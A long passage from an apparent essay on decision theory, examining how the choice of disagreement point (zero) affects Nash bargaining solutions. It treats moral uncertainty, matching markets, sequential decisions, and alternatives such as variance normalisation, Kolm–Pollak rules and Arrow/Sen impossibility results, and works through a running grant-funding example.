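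This zero guarantees that nobody does worse than with an equal chance of every house. If we instead count from the number 0 on each person's scale, the Nash solution guarantees only half the value of an equal share, according to *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets* (2021). Shifting or rescaling someone's values doesn't change the result, so the result doesn't reflect how strongly one person feels compared with another, as Abebe and colleagues point out. If everyone likes house 1 best and is indifferent between the rest, each person gets an equal chance of house 1, even if one needs it desperately and the others barely care.

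An example from the same paper shows how far the two random zeros can differ. The first of five people values only house 1. Each of the other four values house 1 at 1 and a second house, different for each of them, at slightly less, such as 0.99. With the uniform point as the zero, the Nash solution gives house 1 to the first person for certain and gives each of the others their second house.

Drawing a single dictator would leave ties here whoever was drawn, because that person would care only about their own house. Random serial dictatorship avoids these ties by drawing an order in which people take their favourite remaining house. Person 1 then gets house 1 only one time in five, which Abebe and colleagues use to show how unfair this method can be. Bargaining from that lottery wouldn't help, because each of the other four already has a one in five chance of house 1 and would be worse off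 without it, if only by a hundredth of a unit per unit of probability, so no change can leave everybody at or above their zero.

With the uniform point as the zero, a person can gain by claiming to like a house they don't want, as Aziz and Brown (2020) prove in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*. In their example, persons 1 and 2 want only house 1, persons 3 and 4 want only house 2, and person 5 wants any of the other three. Everyone's utility is 1 for a house they want and 0 for any other. If everyone is honest, persons 1 to 4 each have a 1/2 chance of getting the house they want.

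If person 2 falsely claims to want house 2 as well, person 2's zero rises from 1/5 to 2/5. The first four people can have a total utility of 2 between them, their zeros add up to 1, and the product is highest when they share the remaining 1 equally. Persons 1, 3 and 4 therefore get 1/5 + 1/4 = 9/20 each. Person 2 appears to get 2/5 + 1/4 = 13/20, made up of an 11/20 chance of house 1 and a 1/10 chance of house 2. Person 2 doesn't want house 2, but the claim has raised their chance of house 1 from 1/2 to 11/20.

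The lie works only because it changes the zero. If we count from an unwanted house, which everyone values at 0, person 2 has a 1/2 chance of house 1 with or without the lie. Aziz and Brown show that with utilities of 0 and 1, maximising the plain product over matchings is equivalent to a rule that no group can manipulate. This is an exception to their expectation that their negative results extend to any other disagreement point. For a related bargaining mechanism with more general utilities, *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (Tröbst and Vazirani, 2024) proves that lying can at most double a person's expected utility.

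The problem remains even when people report their preferences honestly. If person 2 really were happy with either house, the solution would be the same, and person 1 would envy person 2's better chance of house 1. The uniform point favours parties that like many of the options, because they have a high average and therefore a high zero.

### Counting the options

The housing case has an obvious list to draw from, since there are as many houses as people and everyone must get exactly one. But Abdullah's list depends on who applied and how they divided their projects. The migraine researchers, for example, could submit one application or a separate one for each chemical.

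Suppose the pile contains k copies of a4, so that it holds 3 + k applications. The uniform point is then

d₁ = (45 − 50k)/(3 + k), d₂ = 19/(3 + k)

Every extra copy lowers both averages, but it lowers theory 1's much faster. On the stretch of the frontier between a1 and a3, we found that the best chance of a3 is (d₁ − 5d₂ + 40)/10. Substituting the two averages gives

(45 − 50k − 95 + 120 + 40k)/(10(3 + k)) = (7 − k)/(3 + k)

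This is above 1 for one copy and exactly 1 for two, which means a3 for certain. It then falls, and reaches 0 at seven copies:

| Copies of a4 | Zeros | Abdullah's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (15, 6.33) | a3 with chance 23/27, otherwise a2 |
| 1 | (−1.25, 4.75) | a3 |
| 2 | (−11, 3.8) | a3 |
| 3 | (−17.5, 3.17) | a3 with chance 2/3, otherwise a1 |
| 4 | (−22.1, 2.71) | a3 with chance 3/7, otherwise a1 |
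| 7 | (−30.5, 1.9) | a1 |

The formula doesn't apply when there are no copies, because the zeros are then high enough to move the solution to the other stretch, between a3 and a2.

Someone who wanted the cash transfers (a1) to win would do better to add copies of the rat experiments (a4) than copies of a1. Three extra copies of a4 give a1 a 4/7 chance. With m copies of a1 and one of each other option, a3's chance is 6/(3 + m) for m ≥ 3, so a1 needs eight extra copies to reach an even chance.

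Leaving dominated options out of the draw removes a4, but copies of the other options still affect the result. If the draw includes only a1, a2 and a3, the result is the first row of the table, and adding a second copy of a1 leaves the leaflets with no chance. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much either, because near-duplicates could remain, such as two charities' proposals for cash transfers in neighbouring villages. The random dictator point avoids this problem because a theory's favourite is worth the same however many copies of it there are.

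When options vary continuously, there may be no separate options to count. Suppose someone must choose the size of a square nature reserve with sides of up to 10 kilometres. Drawing the side length uniformly gives an average area of about 33 square kilometres, while drawing the area uniformly gives 50. If the reserve's value under a theory is its area, that theory's zero depends on whether the agent describes the options by side length or by area.

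### Drawing actions or whole policies

Copies can also appear without anybody submitting them. Suppose Abdullah decides at one meeting whether to fund the rat experiments and, if he doesn't, chooses among the other three applications at a second meeting. If he chooses uniformly at random at each meeting, a4 has a 1/2 chance and each of the others has a 1/6 chance.

He could instead draw a whole policy, a complete plan for both meetings. The first meeting has two possible decisions and the second has three, so there are six policies. Three of them fund a4 and differ only in what he would have done at a second meeting that never takes place. A uniform draw over the six therefore gives a4 a 1/2 chance, the same as drawing at each meeting. In general, the two methods agree if a policy specifies an action for every situation that could arise, because drawing such a policy uniformly is the same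 as drawing each of its actions uniformly and independently.

Drawing a policy at random and drawing an action at each meeting give different zeros if Abdullah groups together policies that lead to the same grant. He then has four policies, a4 has a 1/4 chance, and the zeros are back at (−1.25, 4.75). Without the grouping, the zeros are the same as with three copies of a4. So he funds a3 outright if he counts policies by their results, but gives a1 a 1/3 chance if he counts complete plans or draws an action at each meeting. Putting all four applications on one meeting's agenda would also remove the difference.

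The random dictator point depends on how often the agent draws, though not on how many policies there are. Suppose an agent has 80 per cent credence in theory 1 and 20 per cent in theory 2, and each theory favours its own two-year project, which is worthless if abandoned after a year. If one draw covers both years, the zeros are 0.8 and 0.2, and theory 1's project has an 80 per cent chance. If there is a new draw each year, a project is completed only if its theory is drawn both times, so the zeros are 0.64 and 0.04. With credences as the exponents, theory 1 then receives four fifths of the remaining 0.32, which raises its project's chance to about 90 per cent.

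## Separate decisions, joint decisions and existing holdings

In the last example, splitting one draw into two changed the advice because it moved the zeros. Splitting a decision can change the advice even if no zero moves, because a logarithm or a product applies to a total, and the agent has to decide what to include in it.

### Money already in the bank

A reader of one of Garrabrant's posts asked about a fair coin toss that pays either $0.01 or $100. The geometric mean of the two prizes is $1, so someone who applied the logarithmic rule to the prizes alone would prefer a guaranteed $20. If they already have $1,000 and count that too, the toss leaves them with either $1,000.01 or $1,100. The geometric mean of those totals is about $1,048.81, more than the $1,020 they would have after taking the $20, so they would choose the toss.

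Both calculations treat having no money as zero, but the first counts only the prize, so it measures gains from the person's present position. The second counts everything the person owns, so it measures them from being broke. Under the second, anyone who already has more than $6.65 should take the toss, so even a little money changes the advice. Another reader replied that the rule applies to the whole bank account and not to the amount added, which is how Kelly's gambler uses it.

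It can still be unclear what belongs in the account. Suppose someone has $5 in cash and a large pension that they can't touch for 30 years. If they count only the cash, they should take the certain $20, because that gives them a total of $25, while the toss is worth a total of $22.94. If they also count the pension, they should take the toss. Kelly's gambler would leave the pension out because it can't cover the next stake, but someone concerned with their lifetime wealth would include it.

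Future gambles raise the same question. Suppose a person with no money will get the same choice ten times, with all the prizes paid at the end. If they value each toss separately, at $1, they refuse all ten and collect $200. Valued together, the ten tosses are worth about $468, because the chance of losing all ten is below one in a thousand.

### Large caring

The rest of the total doesn't have to belong to the agent. Garrabrant imagines someone who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of the number of paperclips in the quantum multiverse, the many branches into which the universe keeps splitting on one interpretation of quantum mechanics. This person can affect only one branch. If the other branches contain B paperclips and this one contains x, the score is

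ln(B + x) = ln B + x/B − …

When B is far larger than x, the omitted terms hardly matter, so the person should maximise the expected number of paperclips in their own branch. A large background has the same effect as a very low zero. Garrabrant calls this "large caring" and counts it among the arguments that lead people away from the logarithmic rule.

The argument also applies to charity. Suppose 10,000 supporters of a cause have $100,000 each, and one of them can bet their whole fund with a 51 per cent chance of doubling it. A supporter who counts only their own fund would never stake all of it. A supporter who counts the cause's $1 billion expects to gain $2,000, and the penalty for risk in the variance formula is only about $5.

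Garrabrant replies that the argument assumes each supporter cares about much more than they control. If the other supporters reason in the same way, each supporter's decision partly determines what the others do, so none of them can treat the rest of the money as fixed. If they all stake everything on the same event, the cause has a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. By Kelly's formula, it should stake only 2 per cent of its money, or $20 million.

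This reply requires both the decisions and the results of the bets to be correlated. If the supporters bet on 10,000 independent events, the cause will almost certainly end up with between $0.99 billion and $1.05 billion, so the logarithmic rule also recommends betting. Garrabrant accepts this point about independent results.

Another reply is that adding up paperclips across branches already assumes an ordinary average, and the person could care about a geometric average instead. With two equally weighted branches, the score would be half of ln x plus half of ln B. Since B is constant, it does not affect the comparison, and the person is as cautious about x as if the other branch did not exist. Garrabrant suspects that most people who think they care about the total are mistaken, because sums are easier to think about than products.

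That is a weak reason to dismiss the preference. Someone who wants to minimize malaria deaths adds them up because each death matters equally, wherever it happens. Averaging geometrically over branches also brings back the veto, because every option scores zero if one branch is certain to have no paperclips.

### Jenny's two choices

Combining decisions lets several parties trade a concession on one matter for a concession on another. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves give the example of Jenny, who has two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction.

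Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism, theory 1, and a common-sense morality, theory 2. Theory 1 slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Theory 2 strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. In each pair below, the first value is theory 1's and the second is theory 2's:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
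| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Killing is 1 unit better on theory 1 and 19 units worse on theory 2, whatever Jenny does with the money. Reducing extinction risk is 19 units better on theory 1 and 1 unit worse on theory 2, whatever she does about the killing.

Suppose Jenny makes the choices separately and sets each theory's zero at its worse option. If she kills with probability q, the gains are q and 19(1 − q), and their product is highest when q is 1/2. If she funds extinction work with probability q, the gains are 19q and 1 − q, and the best q is again 1/2. The 19s only change the unit, so they don't affect the best q. Jenny therefore tosses a coin for each choice. All four combinations are equally likely, and their average value is (0, 0).

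Now suppose she chooses among the four combinations at once. Each theory's zero is −10, its lowest value on the Pareto frontier. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk gives each theory a gain of 19, for a product of 361. No lottery has a higher product, because shifting probability towards killing gives theory 1 only 1 unit for every 19 that theory 2 loses, and shifting it towards helping the homeless does the reverse. The two coin tosses give each theory a gain of 10, for a product of 100.

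The overall zeros are the same in both calculations. Theory 1's two worse options are letting two die and helping the homeless, which together are worth −10 on that theory. Theory 2's are killing and reducing extinction risk, which are also worth −10 together. What differs is the product. If g stands for the gains from the first choice and h for those from the second, the joint product is

(g₁ + h₁)(g₂ + h₂) = g₁g₂ + h₁h₂ + g₁h₂ + h₁g₂

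Deciding separately counts only the first two terms. Both are zero for the best combination, because letting two die brings gains of 0 and 19 for theories 1 and 2, and reducing extinction risk brings gains of 19 and 0. The combination's whole score comes from h₁g₂, which is theory 1's gain from the donation times theory 2's gain from not killing.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call a model of one decision a small world and a model of many decisions together a grander one. They consider the grandest model the most fundamental, but nobody can use it in practice. A usable rule should therefore give the same advice across a wide variety of smaller models, and the Nash approach doesn't. Maximising expected moral value does, provided that every theory treats the issues as separable. If the numbers in Jenny's table are in a common unit, letting two die and reducing extinction risk each have a sum 18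 higher than the alternative, whether she considers the choices separately or together.

In *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*, Ponsati and Watson (1997) compare four procedures two parties could use to settle several issues. They prove that the utilitarian solution with equal weights is the only efficient and symmetrical solution that gives the same result under all four. But the Nash solution gives the same result whether the parties settle everything at once or one issue at a time, as long as no agreement takes effect until they have settled every issue, so that the original zero applies throughout.

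### A new zero after each decision

In practice, earlier agreements often take effect before later ones are settled. Suppose Jenny chooses the (9, 9) combination and lets the two people die a month before she is due to donate. If she then sets new zeros for the donation alone, the rule requires a coin toss, and her expected values become −0.5 on theory 1 and 9.5 on theory 2. The toss halves the expected gain that was meant to make up for the earlier loss on theory 1, and leaves the result on that theory slightly worse than if she had tossed a coin both times. If the donation comes first, the expected values are 9.5 and −0.5, so the shortfall is on theory 2 instead.

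The couple with the possible job in California could undo their compromise in the same way. They planned to move to Atlanta if the offer fell through. Once it does, only Boston and Atlanta are left, and a new calculation favours Boston by 5 to 4. They would then pay to abandon a plan they had chosen for this case. If they always recalculate, the wife's expected gain falls from 1.6 to 1 and the husband's rises from 8.2 to 9, so he has a reason to put off the discussion until they hear about the job.

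Perles and Maschler, in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, study this incentive to delay and develop a solution under which the parties always prefer an immediate agreement. Such solutions are hard to combine with Nash's other conditions. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considers two conditions, linearity and the weaker concavity, which concern whether the parties choose before or after uncertainty is resolved. He proves that a Pareto-optimal rule satisfying linearity must be utilitarian. A Pareto-optimal rule satisfying concavity must be utilitarian or egalitarian if its choice also stays the same when unchosen options are removed.

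Resetting the zero makes more sense when each agreement is final, as with annual labour contracts. Suppose two parties can reach any gains with u₁ + 2u₂ = 4 in the first year, and any total gains with u₁ + u₂ = 6 by the end of the second. With the zero at (0, 0), the Nash solution for the first year is (2, 1). If that becomes the new zero, they finish at (3.5, 2.5), whereas settling both years at once would have given them (3, 3).

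O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, examine what happens as the steps become very small. At each moment the parties convert the new gains at the current rate of exchange along the frontier and share them equally. If they restart from any agreement on the resulting path, they continue along the same path. Finding the path requires only each party's ranking of the outcomes, not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. But the path depends on the agenda, and the example above shows that it need not end where a single negotiation would.

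When the parties can reopen an agreement at any time, the zero depends on how long a disagreement would last. Marín-Solano's *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games* reviews two possibilities. If a disagreement ends cooperation for good, the zero is what each party would get from then on without cooperating, and nobody ever does better by abandoning the resulting agreement. But the threat to end cooperation for good isn't credible if the parties can start talking again. If talks can resume immediately, the zero involves only a moment without cooperation, but a party may later do better by leaving.

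Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, calls a bargain time consistent if renegotiating it later yields the original solution. For one class of games, Hoof shows that any bargain acceptable to everyone at the start stays acceptable and is time consistent, but only if the parties are limited to strategies that never change. Neither Jenny's plan nor the couple's is time consistent in this sense if they reset the zeros.

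### Bargaining once over whole policies

Garrabrant proposes bargaining once over complete policies and then keeping to the result. The couple moves to Atlanta and refuses to pay for a switch to Boston. Garrabrant extends this to a couple who never discussed a fallback, saying they should work out which policy they would have chosen in advance and follow it now. With this approach, Jenny would also end up at (9, 9) whichever choice came first.

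The cost is that a decision can depend on other decisions that the agent never has to make. Suppose Jenny must decide about the killing now, but there is only a probability r that anyone will give her $1 million to donate. Count each theory's gains from its worst policy. If she kills with probability q and plans to fund extinction work if she gets the money, the gains are

q + 19r and 19(1 − q)

The product is highest when q is (1 − 19r)/2, or zero if that is negative. With no chance of the donation, she kills with a probability of 50 per cent. A 1 per cent chance lowers this to 40.5 per cent, and at a chance of 1 in 19 or more she always lets the two die. She does so even if the money never comes, in which case nothing makes up for the loss by theory 1's standards.

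The choice also depends on past probabilities. Because the fallback switches when the chance of California is 1 in 27, a couple who once put that chance at 3 per cent should now move to Boston, while a couple with the same preferences and the same two cities to choose from who put it at 4 per cent should move to Atlanta. Couples who never considered California also need to decide which earlier moment to reason from, since the chance may have been different a month before.

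An agent with a rough idea of the overall bargain can simplify the calculation. If a single decision is small compared with each theory's total gain, maximizing the product is nearly the same as maximizing a weighted sum, in which each theory's multiplier is its weight divided by its total gain. This is large caring again, with the agent's other decisions as the background. If Jenny expects both theories to gain equally over her lifetime, she can settle small matters by adding up the theories' values, and she will get the same answer whether she decides them separately or together. But to know the total gains, she has to estimate how all her other decisions will turn out, and she still needs a zero for each theory from which to measure its gain.

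## Rules that fix their own zero or do without one

All the zeros considered so far come from outside the rule. An agent who finds none of them convincing might hope to pick the zero using Nash's own kind of reasoning, or look for a rule that works without one.

### A reference point chosen with the solution

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, imagines two roommates who share the only available flat in town and need to agree on when to clean, cook, play music and invite friends. If they can't agree, they will still live together and settle into some pattern, but nobody can say which one, so their situation lacks the disagreement point that Nash's theory needs.

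Vartiainen therefore chooses two things at once from the available outcomes: a solution s and a reference point r, where s is an acceptable compromise if r is the alternative. The axioms are Nash's, extended to cover the pair:

- Pareto optimality: s lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Scale invariance: rewriting either party's utilities as au + b, with a > 0, doesn't change which outcomes serve as s and r.
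- Symmetry: if the set of available outcomes is symmetrical between the parties, some chosen pair gives them equal utilities at s and equal utilities at r.
- Independence: if we remove some outcomes and at least one chosen pair survives, the chosen pairs in the smaller set are exactly the survivors.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the s and r that maximise

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂)

among pairs in which r is no better than s for either party. So s is the Nash solution measured from r, and r is the available outcome that lies furthest below s by the same measure.

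The proof applies Nash's geometric argument to both points of a pair (r, s) with the highest product. It rescales the utilities so that r is at (−1, −1) and s is at (1, 1). Since s has the highest product of gains over r, no available point lies above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Since r has the highest product of losses from s, none lies below the line u₁ + u₂ = −2. All the available points therefore fit into a symmetrical rectangle with s and r on opposite sides.

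If the whole rectangle were available, some solution and its reference point would lie on the diagonal by symmetry. The solution would be at (1, 1) by Pareto optimality, and the reference point would be as far away as possible, at (−1, −1), by a lemma. This pair is still available in the original, smaller set, so by independence the rule still chooses it. The rest of the proof shows that the rule can choose no other pair.

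For Abdullah's four applications, with equal weights and lotteries allowed, the best pair is the cash transfers, a1, measured from the rat experiments, a4. Its product is 600, compared with 585 for the disease eradication project, a3. If nobody submits a4, the best pair is a3 measured from (13, 7), a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of a1 and a 30 per cent chance of a2. Both gains are 2, so the product is 4.

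Again, an application that Abdullah would never fund determines which of the others he funds. The independence axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when both members of the chosen pair remain available, and a4 is one of them.

The rule also gives no answer in the simplest conflicts. If a couple can choose only Boston, Atlanta or a lottery between them, no option is better for both spouses than another, so no outcome can serve as a reference point for another. Vartiainen's theorem excludes such cases.

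Other rules are possible if scale invariance is not required, such as maximising (s₁ + s₂) − (r₁ + r₂). The reference point does not affect how this rule ranks any two solutions, because r₁ + r₂ is subtracted from both.

### Adding instead of multiplying

An agent uncertain between moral theories could add their utilities, which requires no zero point, if it had a common unit. One way to construct a unit is to divide each theory's utilities by their range (the best value minus the worst) or by their standard deviation. The agent then picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum. Adding a constant to a theory's utilities leaves both measures of spread unchanged, and multiplying the utilities by a positive constant multiplies both measures by the same constant, so neither the theory's original zero nor its original unit affects the choice.

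Cotton-Barratt and Greaves treat this as the main rival to the Nash approach, and point out that dominated options can affect it too. With equal credences, a3 beats a1 if theory 1's spread is less than 5 times theory 2's, and beats a2 if it is more than 5/9 of theory 2's. The same limits applied to the rates at which very low zeros recede. Calculating the spreads for Abdullah's applications gives:

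| Measure of spread | Applications counted | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Ratio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | All four | 70 | 10 | 7 | a1 |
| Range | On the frontier | 10 | 10 | 1 | a3 |
| Standard deviation | All four | 28.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 | a1 |
| Standard deviation | On the frontier | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | a3 |

Under both measures, the rat experiments switch the grant from a3 to a1, as they did when the zero was the worst available outcome. The repair is again to count only the frontier. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves consider the two approaches roughly equal in this respect.

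Another weakness of the standard deviation is that it depends on how many copies of an option there are. If all applications count and the charity behind the cash transfers submits its proposal four times instead of once, the ratio falls to 4.99 and the charity loses the grant to a3. Copies don't affect the range. Measuring the spread over every possible option, not just the available ones, would avoid both problems, but Abdullah would then need to know the best and worst possible options on each theory.

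In a 2019 draft, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively concluded that the Nash approach was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected moral value. One reason was that its preference for compromise concerns only expected utilities, so it treats an action that every theory regards as a gamble between a wonderful and a terrible result the same as one that every theory regards as safe, if the expected values are the same. The other reason was that its advice depends on whether the agent considers decisions separately or together. They thought the best grounds for resisting their conclusion had to do with fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

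The second reason is weaker if the agent normalises each decision separately. Suppose Jenny has 51 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 49 per cent in common-sense morality, and faces two decisions with two options each. In each decision, a theory's range is the difference in value between the two options, so Jenny follows total utilitarianism however small that difference is. She therefore kills one person and funds extinction work, which is worth 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on common-sense morality. If she instead normalises over all four combinations of options, both ranges are 20 and she chooses the combination worth 9 on each theory. To get consistent advice, she would have to fix the units once, over a large set of decisions, and she would need some basis for choosing the set.

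### Exponential rules

Exponentials ignore shifts for the same reason that logarithms ignore changes of unit. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe the Kolm–Pollak rules, which give an option the score

−(e^(−γu₁) + e^(−γu₂) + …)

for some positive constant γ. If we add b to every utility, the score becomes

−e^(−γb) × (e^(−γu₁) + e^(−γu₂) + …)

and if we multiply every utility by a, it becomes

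−(e^(−γau₁) + e^(−γau₂) + …)

The shift multiplies every option's score by the same positive number, so the order stays the same. The change of unit replaces γ with γa, which gives a different rule. With γ = 1, for example, utilities of 4 and 4 rank above utilities of 2 and 8, but dividing all four by 10 reverses the ranking.

Adding the same constant to every party's utilities doesn't change the rule's ranking of options, but adding b to only one party's utilities multiplies that party's term by e^(−γb), which changes its weight. The parties' utility levels must therefore be comparable as well as their units, so the rule can't be applied to two moral theories with unrelated scales.

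A single agent can avoid choosing a zero by replacing the logarithm with an exponential. With γ = 0.1, a fair toss between 1 and 9 is exactly as good as a certain 4.22, so the agent prefers the toss to a certain 4. It also prefers a toss between 11 and 19 to a certain 14, whereas under the logarithmic rule the preference reversed between the two cases. But if we double the utilities in the first case, the toss is between 2 and 18 and is worth only 7.09, so the agent takes the certain 8. Instead of choosing a zero, the agent has to decide how large a difference in utility counts as a large risk.

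### Freedom in both the unit and the zero

When people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can't be compared, a rule would ideally not depend on the zero or unit chosen for each person's utility. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that no acceptable ranking can meet this requirement. He did so by extending an impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow had proved for parties who can only rank the options.

The theorem concerns rules that turn the parties' utility functions into a complete and transitive ranking of the options. There are finitely many parties, at least two of them, and at least three options. In the form that Blackorby and Bossert give, the conditions are:

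- Unlimited domain: the rule produces a ranking for every possible list of utility functions.
- Pareto indifference: if each party gets the same utility from x as from y, the two options rank equally.
- Weak Pareto: if every party gets more utility from x than from y, x ranks higher.
- Binary independence: if two lists of utility functions give every party the same utility from x, and the same utility from y, then x and y are ranked the same way under both lists.
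- Invariance: replacing each party's utilities by au + b doesn't change the ranking, even if the numbers a > 0 and b differ from party to party.

Every rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, a party whose strict preferences always prevail. If we also require continuity, so that tiny changes in utility never reverse a strict ranking, the group's ranking matches the dictator's.

A comparison of x and y involves two utilities for each party, and each party's scale has two free numbers, a and b. Suitable choices of a and b turn any two different utilities into any other two in the same order. For example, Bill's gains of 12 and 14 from two trades can become 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. An invariant comparison can therefore use only which option each party prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. This makes the utilities no more useful than rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

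With two parties, the rest of the proof is short. Let (p, q) be an option worth p to party 1 and q to party 2. The conditions make all disagreements alike, so party 1 wins every disagreement, party 2 wins every disagreement, or all of them are ties. If they are all ties, then (1, 0) and (2, 0.5) are each as good as (0, 1), so they are as good as each other, although both parties prefer (2, 0.5). The disagreements therefore can't all be ties, so one party wins every disagreement and is a dictator.

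A fixed zero restores some information about strength of preference, as the origin does in Nakamura and Kaneko's theorem, but a zero alone doesn't achieve much. List (2001), in *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route*, supposes that each person's welfare levels can only be ranked and classified as above or below zero. List finds that this opens new but limited ways around Arrow's theorem.

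With a line, a rule can satisfy weak Pareto without having a dictator. For example, one rule ranks options by how many people are at or above the line and lets a particular person break ties. The tie-breaker isn't a dictator, because an option they prefer loses if it leaves fewer people at or above the line. But when everyone is above the line under every option, the tie-breaker's preferences decide the whole ranking.

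In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel examines a richer scale, on which wellbeing can be added like length. Just as we measure length by laying rods end to end, we might join pleasant and painful episodes in sequence and assign numbers so that the value of the combined episode is the sum of the values of its parts. An episode that adds nothing then has a value of zero, and only the unit is left to choose. Nebel leaves open whether wellbeing can be measured this way.

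On such a scale, with no comparisons between people and with a suitably weakened independence condition, there are rules that satisfy the Pareto conditions and have no dictator. Nebel proves, however, that none of them treats everyone alike. The trouble comes from levels below zero:

1. If a rule treats two people alike, (1, −1) is as good as (−1, 1).
2. Doubling the first person's unit makes (2, −1) as good as (−2, 1).
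3. Exchanging the two people makes (−2, 1) as good as (1, −2).
4. So (2, −1) is as good as (1, −2), although both people prefer the first.

Nakamura and Kaneko avoid this result because their origin is so low that nobody can be below it. So a natural zero in the middle of the scale, such as a neutral level of wellbeing, would not be enough for an impartial rule when units are not comparable.

One could also reject the invariance condition. Nebel reports Sen's observation that such conditions fail to distinguish real changes in wellbeing from changes in the scale used to measure it. Goodsell draws a similar distinction between new outcomes and new numbers for the same outcomes. Someone who sets the zero at a named outcome can give this reply, but it doesn't determine which outcome to name.

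Rules that derive a zero or a unit from the options satisfy the invariance condition and have no dictator, but they violate binary independence. Suppose Abdullah normalises by the range of all four applications, and theory 1 assigns the rat experiments a value of −20 instead of −50. Then a3 ranks above a1 instead of below it, although both theories assign a1 and a3 the same values as before. Vartiainen's rule reverses its choice in the same way.

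### Weaker kinds of independence

Some recent work on bargaining relaxes Nash's independence condition because removing unchosen options can weaken one party's bargaining position. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura 2025, not the Nakamura of the 1979 theorem) requires consistency only when all the parties' best attainable gains are equal, both before and after the removal.

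One family of rules divides each party's gain by the best gain it could get, then multiplies the results, with weights that can vary from one option to another. Nash's rule is at one extreme of this family, and a rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 is at the other. Their rule gives every party the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

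*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (Nakamura 2025) uses the same division for a different reason. Nakamura interprets a person's best attainable utility as their ability, and argues that if two people produce goods from a shared stock of capital, and one is more productive only because of greater past effort, the more able person should get more. The proposed rules take weighted sums of the divided utilities, using various sets of weights, and judge an option by its lowest sum. With only equal weights, this is a plain sum, and with all possible weights, an option is judged by the smallest fraction any person gets.

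*Rational Bargaining* defends the plain sum of divided gains. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under Nash's rule the arbitrator should toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its results. The paper therefore requires that an option that is best without lotteries remain among the best when lotteries are allowed. It attributes some of the coin's appeal to people's liking for fair procedures, so it asks us to imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. This won't persuade someone who thinks an equal chance is valuable in itself.

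The paper's other conditions are incompatible with Nash's full independence condition. Restoring that condition means giving up invariance to the parties' units, which yields the ordinary utilitarian sum. The paper suggests using this sum when utilities have an absolute meaning, such as what people are willing to pay.

All these rules measure gains from a disagreement point or status quo that they take as given. Even the sum depends on it, because the distance from the zero to a party's best option sets that party's unit. We can see this by applying three of the rules to Abdullah's applications with equal weights:

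| Rule | Zeros at (0, 0) | Zeros at (−50, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | a3 | a1 |
| Sum of gains, each divided by the best possible gain | a3 | a1 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's equal fractions | a3 with chance 20/23, otherwise a2 | a3 with chance 5/6, otherwise a1 |

The last rule changes least, but all three respond to the zero.

Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, don't require a rule to compare every pair of options. They explain why logarithms appear. If the parties' units don't matter, multiplying one party's gain by a constant in every option can't change the ranking. This multiplication adds a constant to the logarithm of the gain, and a continuous, complete ranking that ignores such additions must order options by a weighted sum of logarithms. If the ranking can leave some pairs uncompared, other rules are possible, such as one that rejects an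 option only when another has a higher Nash product under each of several sets of weights.

Nakada and Nakamura fix the zero at the point of disagreement, but an agent could treat uncertain zeros in the same way and reject only options that do worse than some alternative under every plausible zero. Suppose Abdullah is sure theory 2's zero is at 0 but thinks theory 1's could be anywhere from −50 to 0. He can rule out the vegan leaflets and the rat experiments, but he can't decide between the cash transfers, the disease eradication project and the lotteries between them.
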